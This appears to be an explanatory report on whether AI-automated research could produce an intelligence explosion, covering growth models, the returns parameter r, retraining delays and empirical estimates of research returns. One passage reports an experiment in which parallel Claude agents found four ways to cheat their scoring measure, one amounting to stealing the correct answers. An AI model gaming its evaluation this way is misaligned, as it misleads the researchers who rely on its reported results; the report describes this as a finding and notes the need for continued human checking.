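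Anthropic's employees report a much bigger productivity gain than METR measured. In informal polls in October, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and a gain in one person's productivity may not produce an equal gain for the company. Months earlier, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its sample size and the way it framed the questions.

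The two numbers are less contradictory than they look, because progress rises less than researchers' speed when the company's stock of chips for experiments doesn't grow too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if every researcher worked about five times as fast, and says that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, seems to imply they would have to work about eight times as fast. But by either estimate, a true 12-fold gain should have more than doubled the pace of progress, so the staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

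AI systems do best on research problems with a score they can check. In an Anthropic experiment described in Dagens PS's *Nu förbättrar AI sig själv*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel to improve a weaker model's performance. They scored 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for human researchers who had spent a week on the same problem. The agents also found four ways to cheat on the measure, one of which amounted to stealing the correct answers. Anthropic held that the cheating did not invalidate the main result but concluded that people would have to keep checking automated researchers' results and methods.

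Work without a clear score remains harder for AI models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Chan and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days. Companies' internal models are stronger than their public ones, so such tests lag the strongest models by some months.

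### Whether large numbers help

In his second guest post, from October 2026, Naam disputes the premise that more researchers mean much faster progress. He grants that running many agents in parallel gets many problems solved sooner, but he doubts that it lets them solve much harder problems. He thinks self-improving AI would need the conceptual breakthroughs that come from solving those harder problems.

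Naam sorts the possible returns to adding agents by how quickly they shrink. If output grows as the number of agents to the power of 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents. At 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds only the same fixed amount of output. In the worst category, output stops growing altogether. He argues that the clearest evidence from larger teams of agents points to logarithmic returns or worse.

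Many forecasts use much more generous assumptions. Forethought's illustrative model assumes a λ of 1, so twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues' calculation of how fast progress could accelerate uses a λ of 1.4, so doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast. With that λ, a thousandfold increase in the workforce would make progress almost 16,000 times as fast on the first day, which is hard to believe even if historical data on much smaller changes support a λ of 1.4.

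Naam also points to OpenAI's own use of agents. Tokens per researcher rose 124-fold, but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This implies an exponent of about 0.1, but it is a poor measure of returns. Tokens measure how much computation the agents use, and some of that may go to code, monitoring or troubleshooting that leads to better experiments instead of more of them. The number of experiments also depends on how many chips are free.

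Naam's stronger evidence comes from experiments in which groups of agents, about 100 at the scale he charts, work on the same problem. These experiments are the better guide to AI research if progress depends on a few hard ideas. But if a company has thousands of separate questions to answer, such as which training data or settings work best, it can give each agent its own question, and Naam accepts that output on independent jobs can grow almost in proportion to the number of agents.

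The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI research has plenty of the easier kind of work. He compares it to the mathematics at which current systems excel, where persistence turns up many results within reach. His example is the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI's systems solved in 88 hours. About 10,000 agents worked a combined 880,000 hours, or a century of uninterrupted work. A hundred agents would have needed a year to put in the same hours.

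Naam answers that knowing how many agents OpenAI ran doesn't establish what the additional ones contributed, which somebody has to measure. But the result counts against the idea that large teams are useful only for routine work, because generations of mathematicians had failed to solve the problem.

Both observations can be right. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and somebody can check whether a solution is correct. Ten thousand independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 50,000 have more than a 99 percent chance. After that, more attempts add almost nothing. If the model lacks an idea that the solution needs, no number of copies will solve the problem. Copies of the same model also tend to fail in the same places, so extra attempts help less than independent ones would. On a collection of problems, the share solved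 would climb steeply and then level off, as in the saturating curves that Naam describes, at a level that depends on the model.

The same reasoning underlies the objection that many mediocre researchers don't add up to one excellent one. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a good example, though they use it to argue that smarter AI systems would be worth more than additional ones. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against "the world", in which four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed the position and voted. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that in some fields, exceptional researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their peers.

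The objection is weaker if AI systems match the best researchers, since a company would then be adding the equivalent of copies of a top researcher rather than many weaker ones. Copying AI systems would also avoid the fall in average ability that comes with hiring more people. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu's finding that this fall accounts for about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect, which suggests a λ closer to 1 for AI researchers than for people.

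A developer can also run fewer copies and use the freed compute to improve the output of the rest, by letting each copy think longer or, where answers are easy to check, make many attempts and keep the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that any one such technique lets a model match one trained with about ten times the compute, if it uses somewhat more than ten times as much compute when it runs. On that estimate, a company able to run 20 million copies could instead run somewhat fewer than 2 million, each performing like the model trained with more compute. A company whose extra copies have stopped finding anything new would lose little by doing this.

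## When AI research would sustain its own acceleration

In the example of a thousandfold jump in research effort, the burst of progress faded because the company never used its better software to run more AI researchers. A real company would, and the additional researchers would help it find further improvements.

Feedback of this kind is common in technology and doesn't always speed up progress. Chan and colleagues mention that better computer chips run better chip-design tools, yet each doubling of chip density took more researchers than the one before. The feedback could be much stronger in AI, because once AI systems do all the research, doubling their efficiency doubles the entire research workforce.

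### The break-even condition

In the Jones equation, dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β), the number of researchers L used to depend on hiring. With AI researchers, it depends on the chips and the software:

L = C · A

C is the compute a company uses to run AI researchers, and A is the efficiency of their software. Putting C · A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing this by A gives the growth rate, δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). Since the chips stay fixed, only the last factor changes. The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio of λ to β is r, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

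Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, which makes r 1.5. When the software doubles, so does the workforce, which would by itself make progress 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as fast. But further gains also become 2^0.4, or 1.32, times as hard to find, so progress speeds up by about 15 percent with every doubling. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75, and progress slows by about 13 percent with every doubling.

In this report, r means λ/β, whereas Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The two are easy to confuse because both equal 1 when λ = β, but they generally differ otherwise. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, Ord's r is 1.2 and this report's r is 1.5.

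The formula covers capability gains only if modellers convert them into an equivalent number of extra AI copies, as Forethought does. This makes A hard to measure. The derivation also treats thinking as the only input to research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same threshold but cautions that experiments probably matter too. If better software doesn't make experiments much cheaper to run, the model overstates the case for acceleration.

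The derivation also assumes that AI systems do all the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead lets AI take over research tasks gradually, which splits the condition in two. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the supply of AI labour must more than double. The amount of research that people and AI could do together with unlimited AI labour must also more than double. This amount grows as people have fewer tasks left to do.

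Improvements in efficiency and capability cannot make up for each other. If only efficiency improves, more and more AI systems wait for people to finish the remaining human tasks. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. But research does not have to become fully automated for acceleration to continue. In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate indefinitely while the human share of tasks shrinks but never reaches zero.

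The threshold can also apply to a whole industry. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares how much an improvement raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes the next improvement. In the Jones equation with fixed chips, the ratio of the two equals r. Burtsev then extends the model to companies that learn from each other. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Each company's progress would fade alone, but together they get 1.1 new improvements for every old one, so their progress sustains itself.

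Burtsev points out that fast progress doesn't prove that the threshold has been crossed. A company with weak feedback can still move quickly by spending heavily. A company can also cross the threshold while its progress still looks ordinary.

### Counting papers

Forethought's toy model illustrates the two outcomes. A company starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month and never becomes more productive. Papers improve only software efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. The first doubling takes two papers. In one version of the model, each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and in the other, 1.5 times as many.

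| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers needed (fading) | Months | Papers needed (accelerating) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Fifth | 16 | 162 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.6 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. In the fading one, the number of papers needed triples while the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes 50 percent longer than the last. In the accelerating one, each doubling takes 25 percent less time than the last. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the total approaches eight months, when the model reaches infinite efficiency. If the number of papers needed exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months and growth would be exponential.

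### The pace of each doubling

These two versions correspond to r values of about 0.63 and 1.7. By the definition of r, one doubling of the software requires 1/r doublings of cumulative research effort, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Twice as many researchers share that work, which halves the time if λ is 1, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

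Forethought works through two cases in which the first doubling takes a month:

- If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much work and 35 percent more time than the last. The first five take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days.
- If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last. The first five take about 30, 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and the model reaches infinity before the end of the third month.

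Progress fades in the first case, but the software still improves 32-fold in about ten months. Forethought considered that roughly comparable to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems in 2025, when hardware was also improving. In the second year, the software improves only about fourfold.

Progress that slows over time can still be fast if it starts at a high speed. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling takes three days and r is 0.9, the first year would bring about 30 doublings, or five years of progress at the 2025 pace. The second year would bring about a year and a half of progress at that pace.

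When researchers duplicate each other's work, progress speeds up or slows down more gradually. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use the general rule that each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The parameter p is λ reduced further because progress also depends on experiments, and its median value in their paper is 0.3. With an r of 2.5 and a first doubling of one month, the model reaches infinity after about three months if p is 1, but after eight and a half if p is 0.3.

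With an r of 0.7, progress fades more slowly when p is low. Software improves about 46-fold in the first year if p is 1 and about 340-fold if p is 0.3. This comparison assumes the same progress in the first month, but a low p also makes the initial jump from automation smaller, so the result isn't an argument for duplication.

Steady exponential growth requires an r of exactly 1, which seems unlikely to happen by chance. But Forethought suggests that governments and companies could keep growth close to exponential by slowing research whenever progress seemed too fast and loosening the restrictions whenever it seemed too slow. Something similar happened in the COVID-19 pandemic, when lockdowns and reopenings kept the number of people each patient infected close to 1 for long periods.

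### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In these models, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this happens because economists assume that the pace of progress depends on a power of A. With other formulas, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date.

His main example is dA/dt = A · log(A), where the growth rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of A. A squares over each fixed stretch of time, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. Even so, A never becomes infinite in finite time, because the doublings don't speed up enough. They take roughly 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, then 3 months, and the total of these times grows without limit. A hundred doublings take about five years, and a million take about 14.

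If the power of A is above 1, each doubling takes a constant percentage less time than the last, as in the accelerating version of the toy model, so the doubling times add up to a finite total.

Ord suggests one way the A · log(A) formula could arise. If the number of AI researchers grows with A, and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others make discoveries, the first effect could produce the A and the second the log(A). He concedes that any duplication or fishing-out effect could easily spoil the match. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred this formula for the same reason and because it avoids infinity.

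A rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence that a process will reach infinity in a finite time. If some measure of AI grew 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and the pattern continued, the measure would eventually exceed any exponential but still be finite at every date.

### Progress in rounds

Ord gives a stronger reason to doubt that growth would go to infinity. In the equations so far, an improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, somebody has to find the improvement, build it into a new system and start using that system. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, by analogy with the time between generations in a population or an epidemic.

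If rounds of improvement have a minimum length, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The formula dA/dt = A², which reaches infinity when improvement is continuous, then gives growth like that of dA/dt = A · log(A). Such growth had looked like a narrow special case, but it becomes, in Ord's words, "the default" for growth that is faster than exponential.

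A vertical rise in finite time is still possible if the rounds themselves get shorter. Ord's theorem states that it happens when two conditions hold, and only then. The lengths of all the rounds, added up forever, must come to a finite total, and capability must pass every level if the rounds continue long enough. Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Ord gives an example on each side:

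- In the first process, the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. The improvements are staggering, but the lengths of the rounds add up to more than any number, so A is finite at every date.
- In the second process, the rounds shrink very slightly faster (round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year), and each adds only 1/n to A. The additions get smaller and smaller, but they pass every level in the end, and the rounds add up to a finite total. A reaches infinity.

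Whether growth is mathematically singular may matter little in practice. If A starts at 1 in both processes, it is a number of more than 600 digits in the first after four rounds, or 25 months. In the second, it has reached only about 3 by then and would take about another century to reach infinity. Only the second process is singular, but the first would be far more alarming to live through. Ord acknowledges that classifying growth by what happens at infinity may fit the real world poorly.

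The theorem does show that the quantity to watch is the generation time, the length of each round of improvement. Doubling times can fall even if rounds aren't getting shorter. Suppose every round takes three months, but successive rounds improve a system 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold. The doubling time falls from three months to about 11 days, and keeps falling if the pattern continues, although the company still completes only four rounds a year. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main phases of training.

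### How short a round can get

In Ord's examples, the feedback loops in AI development range in length from seconds, for a better scaffold around an existing model, to decades, for a successor to the light-based process that prints today's most advanced chips. The short loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that repeatedly redesigned its own scaffold would probably soon run out of gains unless the model inside it also improved.

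Training the model itself takes longer, about three months for a leading one. Pretraining, the long first phase, gives the model most of its general abilities, and the shorter post-training phase then refines specific skills and behaviour. If improvements in the training method have to wait for the next run, a company that discovers something new every day may still wait months before those discoveries make its researchers better.

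Forethought describes several ways around the delay. Companies could concentrate on scaffolding, prompts and post-training, or learn to modify parts of a finished model without retraining it. They could also shorten training runs. If a company with two-month runs made training 30 times as efficient, it could put the whole gain into a more capable model, or cut the run to a third of its length and still have ten times as much effective compute. The length of a run is partly a business decision, and faster progress would favour short runs because each model would soon be outdated.

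If the first run takes two months and each later run is 10 percent shorter than the one before, an endless series of runs takes 20 months. If each is 25 percent shorter, the series takes eight months. Both series meet Ord's condition on the length of rounds. But a company must use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs, so software has to improve fast enough for the remaining gains to sustain the acceleration.

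In a simple calculation, retraining delays acceleration only modestly. On the median assumptions in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), software has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. Halving the length of training takes one more doubling, for a total of about six. The delay matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

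Forethought also ran a small simulation in which software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025 by the time AI research becomes fully automatic. The table shows how long the model takes to reach infinity. When the model includes retraining, half the compute goes to research and half to continually training new versions. The faster scenarios also start with faster doublings.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
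|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining slows the explosion by a factor of two to three and a half but doesn't prevent it. The effect is larger than in the simple calculation because the simulation starts with long training runs when software is already improving quickly. In the calculation, companies have been shortening their runs all along. Retraining would therefore be a bigger obstacle if full automation came as a surprise.

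When Davidson and Houlden added a retraining delay to their model, their forecasts changed by at most two percentage points. One reason is that companies can lengthen training runs again when progress slows, which makes the slowdown less abrupt.

The weak point of these calculations is their assumption about how much training runs can be shortened. Using more chips to finish a run sooner works only if the chips can share the work efficiently. Forethought notes that retraining could otherwise cause a much longer delay. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that companies could make the rounds arbitrarily short.

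In Burtsev's model, if each improvement leads to 1.5 further improvements and a development cycle takes at least six months, the effect of an extra improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, no matter how many researchers the company runs. Only a shorter cycle or stronger feedback would raise that limit.

### From human speed to machine speed

A minimum length for rounds changes the expected shape of an intelligence explosion. If each round improves AI by a fixed proportion, Ord expects four phases:

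1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs. Growth is now faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. AI approaches some limit, and progress levels off.

Suppose each round of AI research improves the software twofold. The first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes 25 percent less time than the one before, but never less than a month. Without that minimum, the improvement would become infinite after four years. With it, the software improves about 4,000-fold in those four years. It then improves another 4,000-fold every year until it nears a limit, compared with twofold in the first year.

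The result depends on each round bringing the same percentage gain. If each round instead adds a fixed amount, growth in the third phase is linear and progress slows in percentage terms. Ord finds the exponential version quite plausible, but he notes that growth doesn't need to be faster than exponential to be dangerous. If AI research ran ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, people would face a decade of progress every year.

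### If the returns fall along the way

All the calculations with r treat it as a constant. Forethought defends this as an approximation, with evidence from several fields of technology, but expects r to fall eventually. A fixed stock of chips can run only a finite, though enormous, number of different programs. One of them must be the best, and once researchers find it, more effort brings no progress and r is zero.

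Davidson and Houlden model this by assuming a ceiling on software and subtracting the same amount from r with every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. The table compares an r that stays at 2 with one that starts at 2 and falls to zero over 20 doublings. In both cases, the first doubling takes a month and λ is 1.

| Improvement in software | r at this point, if it falls | Time taken with r constant at 2 | Time taken if r falls |
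|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 1.5 | 2.8 months | 2.9 months |
| 1,000-fold | 1 | 3.3 months | 3.6 months |
| 33,000-fold | 0.5 | 3.4 months | 4.2 months |
| 260,000-fold | 0.2 | 3.4 months | 6.6 months |
| 1,000,000-fold | 0 | 3.4 months | about 12 years |

The two versions hardly differ at first. Acceleration stops after ten doublings, when r reaches 1, but by then a doubling takes only three days, so the software improves another 32-fold in under three weeks. Most of the delay comes just below the ceiling, where the last doubling takes more than ten years.

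This result depends heavily on a high starting value of r and a distant ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is again 20 doublings away, r falls below 1 after three or four doublings, so progress starts to slow when the software has improved only about tenfold.

Davidson and Houlden say their assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might fall while the software is still far below its ceiling, because further gains need enormous experiments, or they might not fall until the software is within a factor of ten of it. Burtsev likewise treats self-sustaining acceleration as a phase that ends when research gets too hard, though a scientific breakthrough could extend it.

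r could also be lower at full automation because less capable AI systems may already have found many of the easy improvements. Forethought concludes that the earlier full automation arrives, the more likely r is to be above 1 when it does.

Historical data can't settle how r will behave, because they come from years in which staff, compute and software all grew together, whereas the models describe a case in which the supply of researchers explodes while the chips stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues say that measuring the returns to research outside steady growth is still an open problem.

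Ord adds that a measurement over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because a singularity depends on everything that happens beyond that range. He still counts returns above the threshold as evidence for an explosion and returns below it as evidence against. He would also look at how the returns have been changing, and at how quickly and how far companies can shorten the rounds.

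## Estimates of the returns to AI research

No company has yet handed all its research to AI systems while keeping its chips fixed, so nobody can observe r directly in that case. Economists infer it from years when people did nearly all the work, dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. Most central estimates lie between 0.8 and 2, and most of the ranges around them include the threshold of 1.

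### From growth rates to r

When software improves at a constant rate, the Jones equation implies that r is the ratio of two growth rates, g_A for software efficiency and g_L for research effort:

r = λ / β = g_A / g_L

If software efficiency doubles every 8 months and research effort every 12, r is 1.5.

Economists state these rates in log points, the natural logarithm of the factor by which something grows. Doubling in a year is a growth rate of 0.69 log points, tripling is 1.10, and growing tenfold is 2.30.

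### One estimate, step by step

Tadepalli (2026) estimates research effort from headcount at leading AI companies. OpenAI's staff has grown by about 0.85 log points a year since late 2022, and headcount across AI companies has grown by about 0.88. Tadepalli uses a growth rate of 0.86, so research effort doubles roughly every ten months.

The efficiency figure is harder to find. Efficiency here means how much computing power a model needs to do a given task, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run on the same chips. Tadepalli's main source tracks the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, using models that anyone can download. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the price fell 3.2-fold a year. Because this figure comes from few models over a short period, Tadepalli gives it half the weight and divides the rest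 among three estimates of training efficiency that each cover about a decade.

| What got more efficient | Gain per year | Log points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running language models at a fixed GPQA score | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Training language models to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Training image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.09 | 1/6 |

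The weighted average is 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold growth. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep progress steady.

To see how uncertain r is, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs. In 95 percent of them r fell between 0.45 and 2.52, and in 56 percent it was above 1. Both conditions in the model, for efficiency and for capability, held in 49 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading these shares as probabilities, because the data are too weak.

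The last row of the table has a large effect on the result. It measures only one part of software progress, while the other rows are meant to cover all of it. If Tadepalli had dropped it and split its weight between the other two training estimates, the average would have been 1.06 log points and r would have been 1.24.

The data also cover different periods. The price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, the staff data start in late 2022, and two of the training estimates go back to 2012. The ratio could be inaccurate if software progress or hiring changed pace between those periods.

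### Estimates from other fields

The best data come from chess. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho at Epoch AI studied Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Its code is public, and its developers estimate how much each change adds to its playing strength. They converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the error follows a normal distribution, there is roughly a one in eight chance that the true value is above 1.

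Erdil and colleagues also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and two kinds of program for solving logic and optimisation problems. They measured research effort by counting authors on relevant papers. For each field they had only an average rate of progress over several years, so they started with a wide range of possible values for r and updated it using that single data point. All four median estimates were above 1, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. They put more weight on chess.

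Even the chess figure is far above the r of about 0.3 for the US economy. Rising difficulty seems to slow progress in software much less than progress in the economy, which is one reason to take the possibility of acceleration seriously.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought give a more optimistic estimate. They compared the pace of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers, and estimated returns of 1 to 4.

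In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made similar estimates for AI fields, again measuring research effort by publications. They estimated an r of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Their range for reinforcement learning was the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71.

Since publications are a poor guide to what happens inside companies, Ho and Whitfill made another estimate from OpenAI's own resources. Between 2022 and 2025, its spending on compute grew by about 1.3 log points a year and its staff by 0.85. They gave compute a weight of about two thirds, its approximate share of research spending, which makes research effort grow by about 1.15 log points a year. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1, so r is about 0.96. (Holding chips fixed would, on their assumptions, cut all these estimates to about a third.)

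| Estimate | Field | r | Range | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | |
| Forethought | Several fields | | 1–4 | Human researchers |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Publications |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Publications |
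| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI | 0.96 | | Staff and compute |
| Tadepalli | Language models and vision | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Staff |

These seven pieces of evidence are not independent, because several use the same estimates of software progress and the two that use company data both rely on OpenAI's staff count.

### How fast software improves

Published estimates of software progress vary more than those of research effort. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (2025), found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Ho's later overview for Epoch AI lists central estimates from 3-fold to 20-fold a year and gives a best guess of about 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The table shows what r would be at each rate under both measures of research effort above.

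| Software efficiency gain per year | Source of the rate | r, staff only | r, staff and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold | Gains that don't depend on scale | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli's average | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| 3-fold | Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI estimate | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.08 | 1.56 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 2.68 | 2.00 |
| 20-fold | Highest central estimate | 3.48 | 2.60 |

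Using the sixfold rate of efficiency progress instead of Tadepalli's nearly doubles r, enough to turn a borderline case into rapid acceleration. In Tadepalli's simulation, both conditions for an intelligence explosion held in 85 percent of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent.

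The sixfold rate describes training, but Tadepalli wants to know how cheaply a company can run its AI researchers, so it isn't simply a better figure that Tadepalli should have used. The interval is also wide, from 2-fold to 50-fold depending on the model family.

One way to measure software progress is to choose a capability level and track how quickly the training compute of models that reach it falls over time. This can give absurd results when there are few models. For example, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out about a month later and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to a 244-million-fold improvement in a year.

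The other method is to fit a statistical model of how capability depends on compute and time. In one of his own papers, Ho assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate of software progress could be as much as nine times slower than Ho's paper estimated.

Ho still thinks an improvement of "several times a year" is about right, because different methods agree and individual cases fit. For example, the small open model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, though both were trained with about the same amount of compute. In the overview, Ho estimates the improvement at 2 to 5 times a year.

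### Which way the errors point

Some of the weaknesses in these estimates make r look too high, and others make it look too low.

AI companies benefit from outside research they didn't fund. For example, many language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network. Researchers developed them for image recognition. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research in AI companies, so counting only the companies' staff overstates the growth of effort and makes the estimate of r too low. Tadepalli cites growth of 23 percent a year in research and engineering staff across the whole sector. If half of the useful research came from people whose numbers grew at that rate, Tadepalli's estimate of r would rise from 1.07 to about 1.7. The correction would be smaller if outside ideas often fail at the scale of leading models.

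Estimates of r that use paper counts to measure research effort are probably too high, because paper counts miss secret work and compute, both of which have grown quickly. But Chan and colleagues point out that the bias can go either way, depending on where researchers draw the boundaries of a field. If they leave out a neighbouring field that contributed ideas and grew more slowly, their estimate of r will be too low.

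Tadepalli assumes that AI did only a small share of the research in the period studied. That was reasonable for 2023, but METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. If AI already adds 0.2 log points a year to research effort, the true r is about 0.87, not 1.07. This error will grow as AI does more of the work, unless economists count AI labour.

Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives r only if software improves at a constant rate. If progress is speeding up, some of the extra research effort has gone into raising the pace, and the ratio underestimates r. For example, if the growth rate of software efficiency rises by 0.1 log points a year and β is 1, Tadepalli's figures imply an r of about 1.19. If progress is slowing, the ratio overestimates r. Reasoning models may have sped up progress, but the data are too coarse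 to show it.

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs and came out almost six years apart. Tenfold progress a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient. In the Epoch AI overview, Ho attributes much of the difference in efficiency to better training data. AI companies spend billions on data, and estimates that count only staff omit this spending and so overstate r.

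Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, has a similar effect. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Measurements usually include only the small model's compute, so they count savings that depended on first training the large model as software progress. But improvements in data may need less extra compute than improvements in model design, so they could continue with a fixed stock of chips.

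Some improvements reduce compute by a larger factor in larger training runs. In small experiments, a modern transformer (the network design behind today's language models) needed about a sixth as much compute as an older design to reach the same performance. In runs 30 times as large, it needed 1/26 as much. Extrapolating to the largest runs gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold.

The experiments behind these figures, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6. Companies got the large gains because they were training ever larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, they could repeat those gains only by finding new improvements of the same kind. Estimates of r from this period are therefore too high, perhaps by a lot.

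This evidence also has weaknesses. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most 10^18 operations and extrapolated to 10^23, a factor of 100,000. They left out post-training and did not test improvements in data themselves. Ho adds that AI capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

Most estimates measure how efficiently companies train models, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently those models run. Tadepalli finds that both kinds of efficiency have improved about 3-fold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. Chan and colleagues think running costs may be falling faster than training costs. Companies can also use 10 to 100 times as much compute in training to get a model that needs about a tenth as much to run. Economists who counted the resulting fall in running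 costs as a software gain would overestimate r.

Most measures of software progress leave out much of post-training, which makes estimates of r too low. A single post-training technique can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. Developers also tune models to the benchmarks that economists use to measure progress, which makes estimates of r too high.

Nobody knows how large most of these errors are, so they can't be added up. Ho thinks faster software progress makes an intelligence explosion more likely than earlier estimates of r suggested, but the dependence on scale makes it less likely. On balance, he now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but he doesn't rule it out.

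### Whether today's loop is strong enough

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam tentatively estimated in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is to sustain itself. Besides the evidence on short research tasks and on OpenAI's use of tokens, he notes that training and longer thinking both bring steeply diminishing returns, so keeping up the pace takes ever more resources.

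Naam's figure is consistent with an r of about 1 because estimates of r describe a company in which AI does all the research. Naam estimates the strength of the loop as it works now, when people still do much of the research and better software adds much less to the total research effort.

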